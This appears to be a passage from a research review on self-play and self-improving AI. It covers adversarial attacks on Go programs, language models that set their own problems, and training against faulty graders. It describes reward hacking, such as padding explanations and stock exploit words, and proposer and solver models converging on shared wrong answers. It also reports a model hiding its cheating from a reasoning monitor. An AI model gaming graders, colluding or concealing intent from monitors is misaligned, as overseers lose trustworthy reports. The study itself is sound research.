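A 2025 experiment indicates that neither explanation is complete. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from the same million human games, without any self-play. The networks then played the original ring adversary from 24 recorded positions in which a ring had already formed, 30 times each. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of games and against the mixed network in 24%.

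The design therefore made a large difference here, and a network can have the weakness without playing itself. Perhaps rings are as rare in human games as in self-play. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's first defence also did well against the original adversary until Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further.

KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. *Transformers Are Here: Better Analysis for Everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports much stronger play at almost the same speed and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, which was already superhuman when the ring attack succeeded, so they do not show whether a newly trained adversary could beat the new networks.

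Tseng and colleagues suggested PSRO as a possible defence for Go, since training against a varied archive might uncover and remove ring attacks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of PSRO and league training in a different two-player setting. Each trained player was frozen, and an exploiter was trained against it with a standard reinforcement learning method. Players from these methods were generally harder to exploit than one that had trained without an opponent, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

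## Language models that set their own problems

The rules of Go and StarCraft decide who wins, so self-play provides both opponents and correct verdicts. A language model that practises mathematics by writing its own problems has no such rules, because a new problem comes without an answer. Since 2025 researchers have built many training systems in which one model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, tries to solve them. Here the solver is the candidate and the problems are the tests. Many systems improve quickly at first, but several then stall or get worse.

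### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model and train them in turns. They call the proposer the challenger. Each round has three steps:

1. The challenger practises writing mathematics questions. A frozen solver answers each question ten times, and the challenger's reward depends on how far those answers agree.
2. The trained challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
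3. The solver trains on the questions that remain, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

Both models learn by comparing outputs in groups. Training makes outputs that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every output in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

Let *s* be the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The challenger's reward is min(*s*, 1 − *s*), which peaks when *s* is one half. Huang and colleagues use twice this value. Like reduced virulence, this rule removes the advantage of making tests as hard as possible.

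Suppose the challenger asks how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. If six of the solver's ten answers are 24, then *s* = 0.6 and the challenger receives min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4. If six answers are 20 because of the same mistake, the challenger still receives 0.4, and training then teaches the solver to repeat the mistake.

| Solver's most common answer | *s* | Challenger's reward | Kept for training? |
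|---|---|---|---|
| 24, ten times | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| 24, six times | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 20, six times | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 20, twice | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The filter removes some bad questions, since very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous or has no answer. But neither the filter nor the reward can detect an error that the solver makes consistently.

The challenger also loses reward for repeating itself. If a group of near-copies makes up 15% of a batch, each question in the group loses 0.15 on Huang and colleagues' doubled scale, so a reward of 0.8 falls to 0.65. The penalty depends only on how similar the wording of questions is within the same batch.

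### Gains that fade after a few rounds

Huang and colleagues ran four rounds with models of three sizes and measured their average scores on outside mathematics tests.

| Rounds completed | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Larger models peaked later, but even the largest of the three declined in the fourth round. All three still finished well above where they started.

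One likely cause is that the labels become less accurate as the questions get harder. VentureBeat reports that, judged against a stronger model, 79% of the majority-vote labels were correct in the first round but only 63% in the third.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found another cause. In R-Zero, questions that looked varied within a batch often repeated questions from earlier rounds. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar old ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, while the penalty for repetition within a batch fell. Questions could also need the same reasoning despite different wording, as with a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles.

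R-Diverse keeps a memory bank of past questions. A second model rewrites each question as a short Python program without the story details, and a third turns the program into a list of numbers for comparison. The challenger loses reward if a new question is too similar to its closest match in the bank or to the bank on average. The thresholds are 0.5 for the closest match and 0.25 for the average, and the two excesses count equally. A question with similarities of 0.8 and 0.35 would therefore incur a penalty of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

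| Model | Untrained | R-Zero after five rounds | R-Diverse after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse brings back old questions, much as a hall of fame does, but its two similarity penalties mattered more. The smaller model's final score fell from 52.6 to 51.2 without the old questions and to 49.9 without the penalties. Unlike a hall of fame, the penalties push the challenger away from old tests. GPT-4o still classified 53% of R-Diverse's final questions as repeats.

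Li and colleagues also tested each round's R-Diverse solver on 200 questions from every round, much as in a master tournament. The untrained model correctly answered 47.5% of the first round's questions and 39% of the fifth's, so the questions had become harder. The final solver correctly answered 60.5% and 50.5% of the same two sets, which shows historical progress. Its higher scores on the outside tests suggest that this progress extended beyond the challenger's questions.

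R-Zero's repetition, which Li and colleagues describe as a form of cycling, only loosely resembles the cycling of Nolfi and Floreano's robots. The robots returned to old strategies because those strategies beat their current opponents, whereas R-Zero's challenger can repeat old questions because its penalty doesn't cover earlier rounds. The challenger repeated so many questions from the start that it may never have moved far from its first ones.

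### Narrowing that common measures miss

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's proposer narrows mostly between the first and second rounds, well before some models' scores begin to fall. Two common measures, a count of overlapping words and a count of questions unlike any from earlier rounds, missed this narrowing and stayed flat throughout. It did appear in an estimate of the number of distinct question types and in the proposer's entropy, which measures how varied its choices of the next word are.

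The questions also became too easy. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's questions were in the range that the system keeps for training. This is close to disengagement, since a solver that gives the same answer every time learns nothing from the question.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, bans a different random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, apart from the words needed for formatting, so the proposer can't rely on one template. With a 25% ban, 17.6% of the larger proposer's final questions were in the useful range.

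| Share of vocabulary banned | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

These are the solvers' average scores after five rounds. The stronger ban helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, which was less able to write around the missing words. The two studies also found different declines for R-Zero. In Li and colleagues' runs, the smaller model lost almost its entire gain and the larger one kept more than half. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, the smaller model kept a gain of eight points and the larger one ended close to its starting score. The studies used different tests, and Dineen and colleagues trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers instead of majority votes, so the size of the decline seems to depend on such details.

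Vocabulary dropout made the questions more varied but did not stop the answers from becoming less accurate. With or without it, the share of correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last. To test the effect of variety separately from accuracy, Dineen and colleagues kept only the final-round questions whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 41.3 with questions from vocabulary dropout and 38.2 with R-Zero's own, so the variety itself was useful.

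A similar narrowing occurs when models write database queries. In *SQL-Zero* (2026), entropy fell from 0.34 to about 0.06 by the third round, and accuracy hardly improved after the first.

The closest classical failure is overspecialisation, but the match is loose. In Compare-on-One, random mutation erodes neglected skills. A language model's neglected skills do not necessarily decay this way, and R-Zero's training on mathematics even improved scores on general reasoning tests. Here, a single proposer's outputs become less diverse, whereas a classical population loses different kinds of individual.

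### Checking problems before training on them

Unlike Hillis's lists, which always had a correct order, the questions a language model writes may have no correct answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters more to keep such questions out of training or to reward the solver for the right thing.

The same 4-billion-parameter model served as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print. A filter called the execution gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and printed the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter the pool.

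They also varied the rewards. The solver earned points either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. It gave 16 answers to each problem, and under the agreement reward, an answer that *k* of the 16 shared earned *k*/16. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

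To check that the results did not depend on quirks of Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a matching task in a small language with 15 operations, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives the solver's final accuracy on both tasks.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
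| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, the solver learned in every run with the gate, and training collapsed in every run without it, whatever the rewards. With the gate on, the solver did nearly as well when rewarded for agreement as when rewarded for real outputs.

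Pu and colleagues give two explanations for the collapses. One is that a solver rewarded for agreement among its answers can give the same wrong answer every time. If all 16 answers are "0", each earns the full reward of 1, while a single different answer would earn only 1/16. Within about 200 steps on Python, the reward was close to its maximum while true accuracy was close to zero.

This closely resembles a mediocre stable state, since no answer would earn more if it alone changed. It also resembles disengagement, because the model learns nothing from 16 equal rewards. One difference is that the score itself is wrong here, whereas chess players who throw games as black still get scores that correctly record who won.

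When the solver earns points for real outputs, unpredictable programs cause the trouble. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like the arbitrary order in which Python lists the members of a set, so the recorded output was of little use as an answer key.

The twin task supports this explanation. Its outputs are always predictable, and solvers rewarded for real outputs did not collapse on it without the gate. Those rewarded for agreement still fell below the untrained model. So the need for a separate gate depends on whether the task already guarantees one definite answer. The twin results are less precise because each comes from 150 problems, and the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could easily be chance.

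Pu and colleagues also report that, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used real outputs. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, and suggest that such a proposer writes clean, well-defined programs, on which the solver reaches a consensus faster. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs, where the programs were also clean and rewarding agreement worked well. On the twin task, moreover, the run whose proposer used real outputs ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

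### A small leak in the gate

In another experiment, the gate let through a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. Neither reward in these runs used the real output. The training gap in the table is the solver's agreement reward minus its true accuracy on the training problems.

| Bad programs admitted | Training gap | Accuracy on new Python problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.674 |
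| 5% | 0.44 | 0.668 |
| 20% | | 0.651 |
| 40% | | 0.004 |

A leak of only 5% nearly tripled the gap but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. That accuracy collapsed when the leak was somewhere between 20% and 40%. The collapse didn't show in a broader average that included other kinds of coding task. At a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%.

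Pu and colleagues compare this with a theory of training on a fixed set of problems, which predicts that learning continues as long as the checker is better than chance. Their gate was better than chance at every leak below 100%, yet training failed well below that level. They argue that bad programs do more damage in self-play because those programs also change what the proposer writes next.

A leak that starts late may also do harm. In one run, the gate was strict for the first 150 steps and then let through 5% of bad programs. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. The run with a 5% leak from the start had no such fall, so the effect of a small leak is uncertain.

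Even with a strict gate, progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, mostly because the rest were the wrong difficulty for the solver. Letting bad programs through the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside instead.

### Agreeing on the same mistake

A proposer and solver can also come to agree on wrong answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, studied a system called Dr. Zero. Its proposer reads documents and writes questions with answers, and its solver looks for the answers with a search engine. A separate model, which had no influence on training, checked the answers against the documents. Over three rounds, the share of cases in which the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% with a 4-billion-parameter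 model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% with a 9-billion-parameter model. Overall agreement also rose, so training appeared to be going well.

Part of the cause was that the solver trained on wrong answers from a document and then repeated those mistakes when it scored new questions from the same document. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore divided the documents into two groups, trained a separate scoring solver on each, and had each solver score only questions from the other group. This reduced shared errors to 3.0% and 3.7%, and raised average scores on seven outside tests from 40.0 to 48.8 for the smaller model and from 42.8 to 51.2 for the larger. A separate scoring solver that had trained on the same documents gave almost no protection. Simione and Nolfi's robots similarly benefited from being checked against opponents they had not trained on.

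The classical counterpart is tacit collusion, as when Ficici and Pollack's generator and friendly predictor settled on sequences of zeros. But Dr. Zero's proposer gets the most reward when only one of the solver's five answers matches its own, and none when all five match. A false answer is therefore rewarded from when the solver first repeats it until the solver always does.

### Systems that kept improving

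*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, observes that self-improvement tends to be strongest where the checks are most reliable. It ranks proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by running code, learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. R-Zero's majority vote belongs to the last group. Two systems with steadier reported gains use other checks.

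In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer receives a known answer from a public training set, searches for related facts, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The question enters training only if the solver can answer it using the documents that the proposer found. In the main contest, the solver has to search on its own, and the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

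Training ran for 150 to 200 steps. An instruction-trained model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on seven question-answering tests from 41.5 to 49.5. When the proposer stayed fixed, the solver reached only 44.2. It soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions correctly, and its scores on two of the outside tests rose and then fell. This is good evidence that letting the problems evolve helped the solver.

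Removing the document check also lowered the average score, from 60.0 to 49.5 on simpler questions and from 41.6 to 36.7 on questions that combine several facts. The proposer could still get around the check. For example, after reading five biographies, it might ask who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those five but impossible to answer by searching the whole collection. Adding four unrelated documents to the check made such tricks harder and gave the best results, while adding seven made the check too confusing.

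*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser anchor. A single 3-billion-parameter model acts as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores questions and answers by written rules, and questions that score below 0.7 out of 1 do not enter the training pool. In most versions, the pool starts with 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers. Training rewards the judge only for presenting scores in the right format, so no reward directly makes its verdicts more or less accurate.

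The model improved for more than 250 steps, whereas R-Zero's reported gains came from 45 solver steps and 15 challenger steps of the same batch size. The best version raised the average score on a wide range of tests from 55.3 to 59.9, but reached only 56.2 without the filter on question quality. A version that began with 16 questions, all written by the model itself, reached 58.5. These gains are modest and come from one small model, but they show that a loop can keep improving for some time without a reliable external check.

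| System | Main check on problems or answers | Reported training length |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 60 solver steps, with a decline by the end |
| Python runs with the gate | Programs must run and repeat their output | Up to 700 steps |
| Search Self-play | Known answers and a document check | 150 to 200 steps |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | Written scoring rules and a quality filter | More than 250 steps |

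The steps differ in size and kind, so the lengths are only roughly comparable.

*J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge's verdicts. The judge learns from pairs of answers whose ranking the system fixes in advance. For example, the system assumes that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, and that an answer built up from smaller parts is better than one given in a single attempt. The system improved for at least ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. Its anchor is an assumption about which way of producing an answer works better, and the judge will learn to prefer the worse answer wherever that assumption fails.

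## Language models trained against graders that make mistakes

Many tasks for language models, such as counselling a patient or writing a story, have no answer key, so developers train the model on the verdicts of a grader. The grader may be another language model, a set of written rules or a statistical model of human preferences. These graders make mistakes, so training against them can lead to reward hacking even if the tests never change.

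### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The grader marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

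In each subject, one copy of the model was trained against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more advanced models also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training, so the trained model could not adapt to the panel's mistakes. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, also recommends scoring with both the training grader and a separate panel, because a controller that has only learned to get high scores from its training grader will score poorly with the panel.

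Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the last check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the grader newly marks 20 equally weighted criteria as met and the whole panel rejects eight of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Subject | Exploitation rate |
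|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The first figures for the weak grader are already far above its overall error rate. This may be because its verdicts on borderline criteria flip easily between met and not met, so these criteria often appear among the new credits even without exploitation. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the starting level. For the same reason, some of the 15–28% under the strong grader, which Mahmoud and colleagues treat as remaining hacking, may be ordinary error.

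Results on HealthBench, an outside test, support the main finding. The medical model trained with the weak grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its grader's scores were still rising. The model trained with the strong grader improved until the end. Each condition had only one run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

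Even with the strong grader, the rubrics had a problem. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A grader could apply every criterion correctly and still favour the worse answer, so this problem is closer to overspecialisation than to a false verdict, and better tests could help.

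### The errors that training exploits

A panel of language models can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task where a program can calculate the true score. In the task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool the agent requests and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by naming those features.

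The true score combines precision, the share of named features that are necessary, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation names. One degraded grader, the sufficiency grader, checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle it. An explanation that names eight features, including those three, gets full marks from this grader. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55.

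Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model against seven kinds of degraded grader, while the exact grader scored every answer in the background. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.667, 0.639 |
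| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Misreads some explanations | 0.865 |

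The model learned to pad its explanations when it was trained against the sufficiency grader. In the first run, the grader's final score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. Training against the outcome-only grader led to disengagement, because the grader soon gave every answer full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The sufficiency and recall-only graders are optimistic, meaning they score explanations above their true value on average. Their errors also favour explanations that name more features, which the model can easily produce, so training can raise the reward while quality falls. A pessimistic grader, which scores good explanations too low, wastes some training but does not push the model towards any particular bad habit. In the original experiments, optimistic errors did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of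 misranking.

The stale grader also scored answers too low. By the end of training its scores were only 0.62 and 0.46, yet the model did about as well as it did with the exact grader. The training method compares answers within a group, so marking every answer down by the same amount has no effect. An outdated grader can still be useful if it ranks answers correctly. However, this result covers only one kind of staleness. A grader can also become outdated because the model starts to produce answers unlike those the grader was built to judge.

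Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a grader's faults before training, by testing how often it picks the worse of two explanations and whether it scores too high or too low. The sufficiency grader picked the worse one 21% of the time, and the outcome-only grader did no better than chance. When they repeated the training with different software and models, the sufficiency grader again lowered the true score, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. They could not explain the difference.

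The damage also depends on how widely the grader accepts the same mistake. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. At first, 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared the same one, the average ended at 16%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. When the grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on the others, but this can't happen if the grader accepts it on every problem. Whether hacking rose or fell depended on the size of the training steps, but it was consistently worse when problems shared the mistake.

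### When the score rises and correctness falls

Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that the grader accepts, and *q* the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the grader's score rises while correctness falls when

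*p* × (change in *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (change in *p*).

The right side is the gain in correctness from the grader accepting more answers, and the left side is the loss from a larger share of the accepted answers being wrong. Suppose *p* is 60% and *q* is 20%, so 48% of answers are correct. If *p* rises by 1 percentage point and *q* by 2, the gain is 0.8 points and the loss is 1.2, so correctness falls by about 0.4 points.

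Two effects change *q*. Accepted errors influence each training update in proportion to how common they are, so a common error tends to become more common. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, or correct answers over accepted errors. If the latter effect is strong enough, *q* falls.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the grader's verdicts cannot reveal the problem. Their proof compares two worlds with the same grader. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training runs identically in both, so the complete record of answers, verdicts and changes to the model is the same. An alarm based only on that record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct answers.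 The proof does not rule out methods that use outside knowledge, such as having an expert read the answers.

The proposed remedy uses audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. At each step, the method works out a change that would make the errors found by audits less likely, removes any part of it that would affect how fast total acceptance grows, and applies the rest. Because acceptance grows as before, any probability that the errors lose goes to correct answers.

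In one test, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence, while the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

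The partial audits probably worked so well because most errors came from one behavior, copying the hint. The formal guarantee assumes a fixed grader and audits that cover all the errors the model makes. A model with many unrelated ways to fool its grader would be much harder to correct.

### Training the grader too

Another remedy for a fixed grader's weaknesses is to keep training the grader as the model changes. *Cooper* (2025) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. With a fixed grader, accuracy on an outside test fell from 58% to below 52% after about 120 steps, as the training reward approached its maximum. When the grader was also trained, the reward stayed near half its maximum and accuracy ended at 58%. Updating the grader therefore prevented the drop, but it raised accuracy little above what the model had reached with the fixed grader before the drop.

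In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The model earned points for judgements that matched the results of trusted software tests. Compared with training on writing alone, with the same number of outputs per problem, the joint training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of one benchmark and by 8.7 points on another. The model's judging also improved more when it practised on its latest programs than on programs it had written before training.

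In joint training, one model both wrote and judged programs, so points for judging could also change how it wrote them. An empty program is easy to judge because it is obviously wrong, so the model could fall into a loop of writing empty programs and correctly marking them wrong. Like tacit collusion in the small games, this gives one role easy success without any progress on the task. Singh and colleagues prevented it by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. If every program is empty, there are no such pairs and judging earns nothing.

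They also had to stop the judge from giving every program a middle score. On a scale where 0 means wrong and 1 means correct, a constant 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Under their rule, a score earns points only if it is within 0.2 of the true value, so 0.5 earns nothing.

These gains depended on reliable software tests, so V1 does not show that a model and its grader can improve together without them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that without outside evidence the two may settle into "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", in which both rely on the same shortcuts and the hacking is harder to see. It describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, the model kept cheating but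 learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning. This supports the warning about concealment, but only the model was learning in that experiment. Dr. Zero is better evidence that two sides can learn the same errors, because both its proposer and its solver were learning.

### What an archive of doubtful verdicts can do

An archive helps most when its labels come from a trusted source. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each time collecting comparisons between the model's latest answers and retraining the grader. A much larger model, standing in for human judges, labelled the comparisons. Training the grader on comparisons from every round gave far better results than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth.

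An archive can also store exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to counsel patients and another to write stories, each against a fixed model of human preferences. Without protection against such exploits, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

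Their method, Dynalize, has another language model look for such habits every five steps and add at most one new penalty to a list. A judge applies the list to every answer, and Dynalize drops a penalty when no answer in its latest sample triggers it. The table gives counselling scores on an outside benchmark.

| Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
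| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |

The language model that wrote the penalties also judged this benchmark, which could have biased the result, but the advantage was similar with a different judge.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the preference model by adding about 15,000 examples of the exploits they had found to its 30,000 original training examples. A model trained against the new version still hacked it, mostly in different ways. Similarly, adding ring attacks to KataGo's training did not protect it against new attacks. However, some protection may carry over between tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack a fixed grader and another to detect the attacks. The detector also helped against exploits on tasks it had not trained on.

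If the same faulty grader supplies all the verdicts, even a complete archive cannot show which verdicts are false, because the archive is only part of the record in Moya and colleagues' proof. The classical guarantees then preserve errors too. For example, if IPCA records a false pass, it may have to keep a candidate that fools the grader. Recorded progress can still be monotonic while true quality falls.

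An archive can still prevent forgetting under such a grader. If it stores the answers along with the verdicts, a better grader or a human expert can later mark the old answers again, and the archive can redo its comparisons. Few projects can check everything, so it matters which errors they look for first. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues recommend starting with wrong answers that the grader accepts and the model already gives to many different questions.

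## The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Double Ratchet: evaluators that evolve under an anchor

When a model and its grader learn together, they can come to share mistakes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Double Ratchet, two systems from the summer of 2026, guard against this with an anchor, a set of trusted labels that the evaluator must agree with and cannot change. Both systems improve AI agents by rewriting their code or instructions instead of training the underlying language model.

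### Agents that edit their own code

An agent here is a language model plus the program around it, including its prompts, tools and the code that controls when to use them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Recent systems replace the proof with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code and scores each new version on a benchmark.

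The Huxley Gödel Machine uses a different rule to choose which agent to edit next. It pools each agent's results with those of all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its only child passes 2 of 10, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its two children pass 7 of 10 each. A's own score is higher, but A's family has passed 8 of 20 tasks and B's has passed 18 of 30, so the search is more likely to edit B. HyperAgents extended self-editing beyond coding by adding a meta-agent, which edits the agent that does the task and can also edit itself.

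All three systems use a fixed score. In a July 2026 post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled because the candidates in a strong population all score about the same. In coevolutionary terms, the tests no longer distinguish between candidates. A fixed benchmark also doesn't help with tasks such as writing a scientific paper, which no automatic test can grade.

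### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, pair each task that is hard to score with an evaluation task that has known answers. Nobody has an answer key for a new paper, but there are plenty of old papers with known accept or reject decisions, so a reviewer can be tested even though a writer cannot. With papers as the example, the search works as follows:

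1. It keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains the code of a writer, a reviewer and a meta-agent that edits the workspace. The code that keeps score is outside, where the meta-agent can't edit it.
2. It freezes one reviewer for a period called an epoch.
3. At each step, it either creates an edited copy of a workspace or tests an existing one on a single task. The frozen reviewer accepts or rejects the papers of every writer in the archive.
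4. Meanwhile, the reviewers in the archive judge papers from the anchor. These reviewers are the challengers.
5. At a checkpoint, the challenger with the best anchor score replaces the frozen reviewer. In a tie, the old reviewer stays.
6. After a replacement, the search erases every result that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the papers themselves, and the new reviewer judges them again if the search returns to their writer.

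Step 5 compares reviewers by a cautious score, the value that a reviewer's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability given its results so far. A challenger that is right on 9 of 10 anchor papers scores about 0.64, while a current reviewer that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73. The challenger has higher raw accuracy, but it does not replace the current reviewer until it has more evidence.

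A hypothetical example shows why step 6 matters. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 18 of writer A's 20 papers and 12 of writer B's 20. The new reviewer then accepts 2 of 10 papers from A and 6 of 10 from B. If the search kept the old results, A would still lead, with 20 of 30 papers accepted to B's 18. With the old results erased, B leads by 60% to 20%.

### Two bounds

Let *Q* be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate of *Q* is off by at most η. Iacob and colleagues prove that a replacement can then lower the score by at most 2η:

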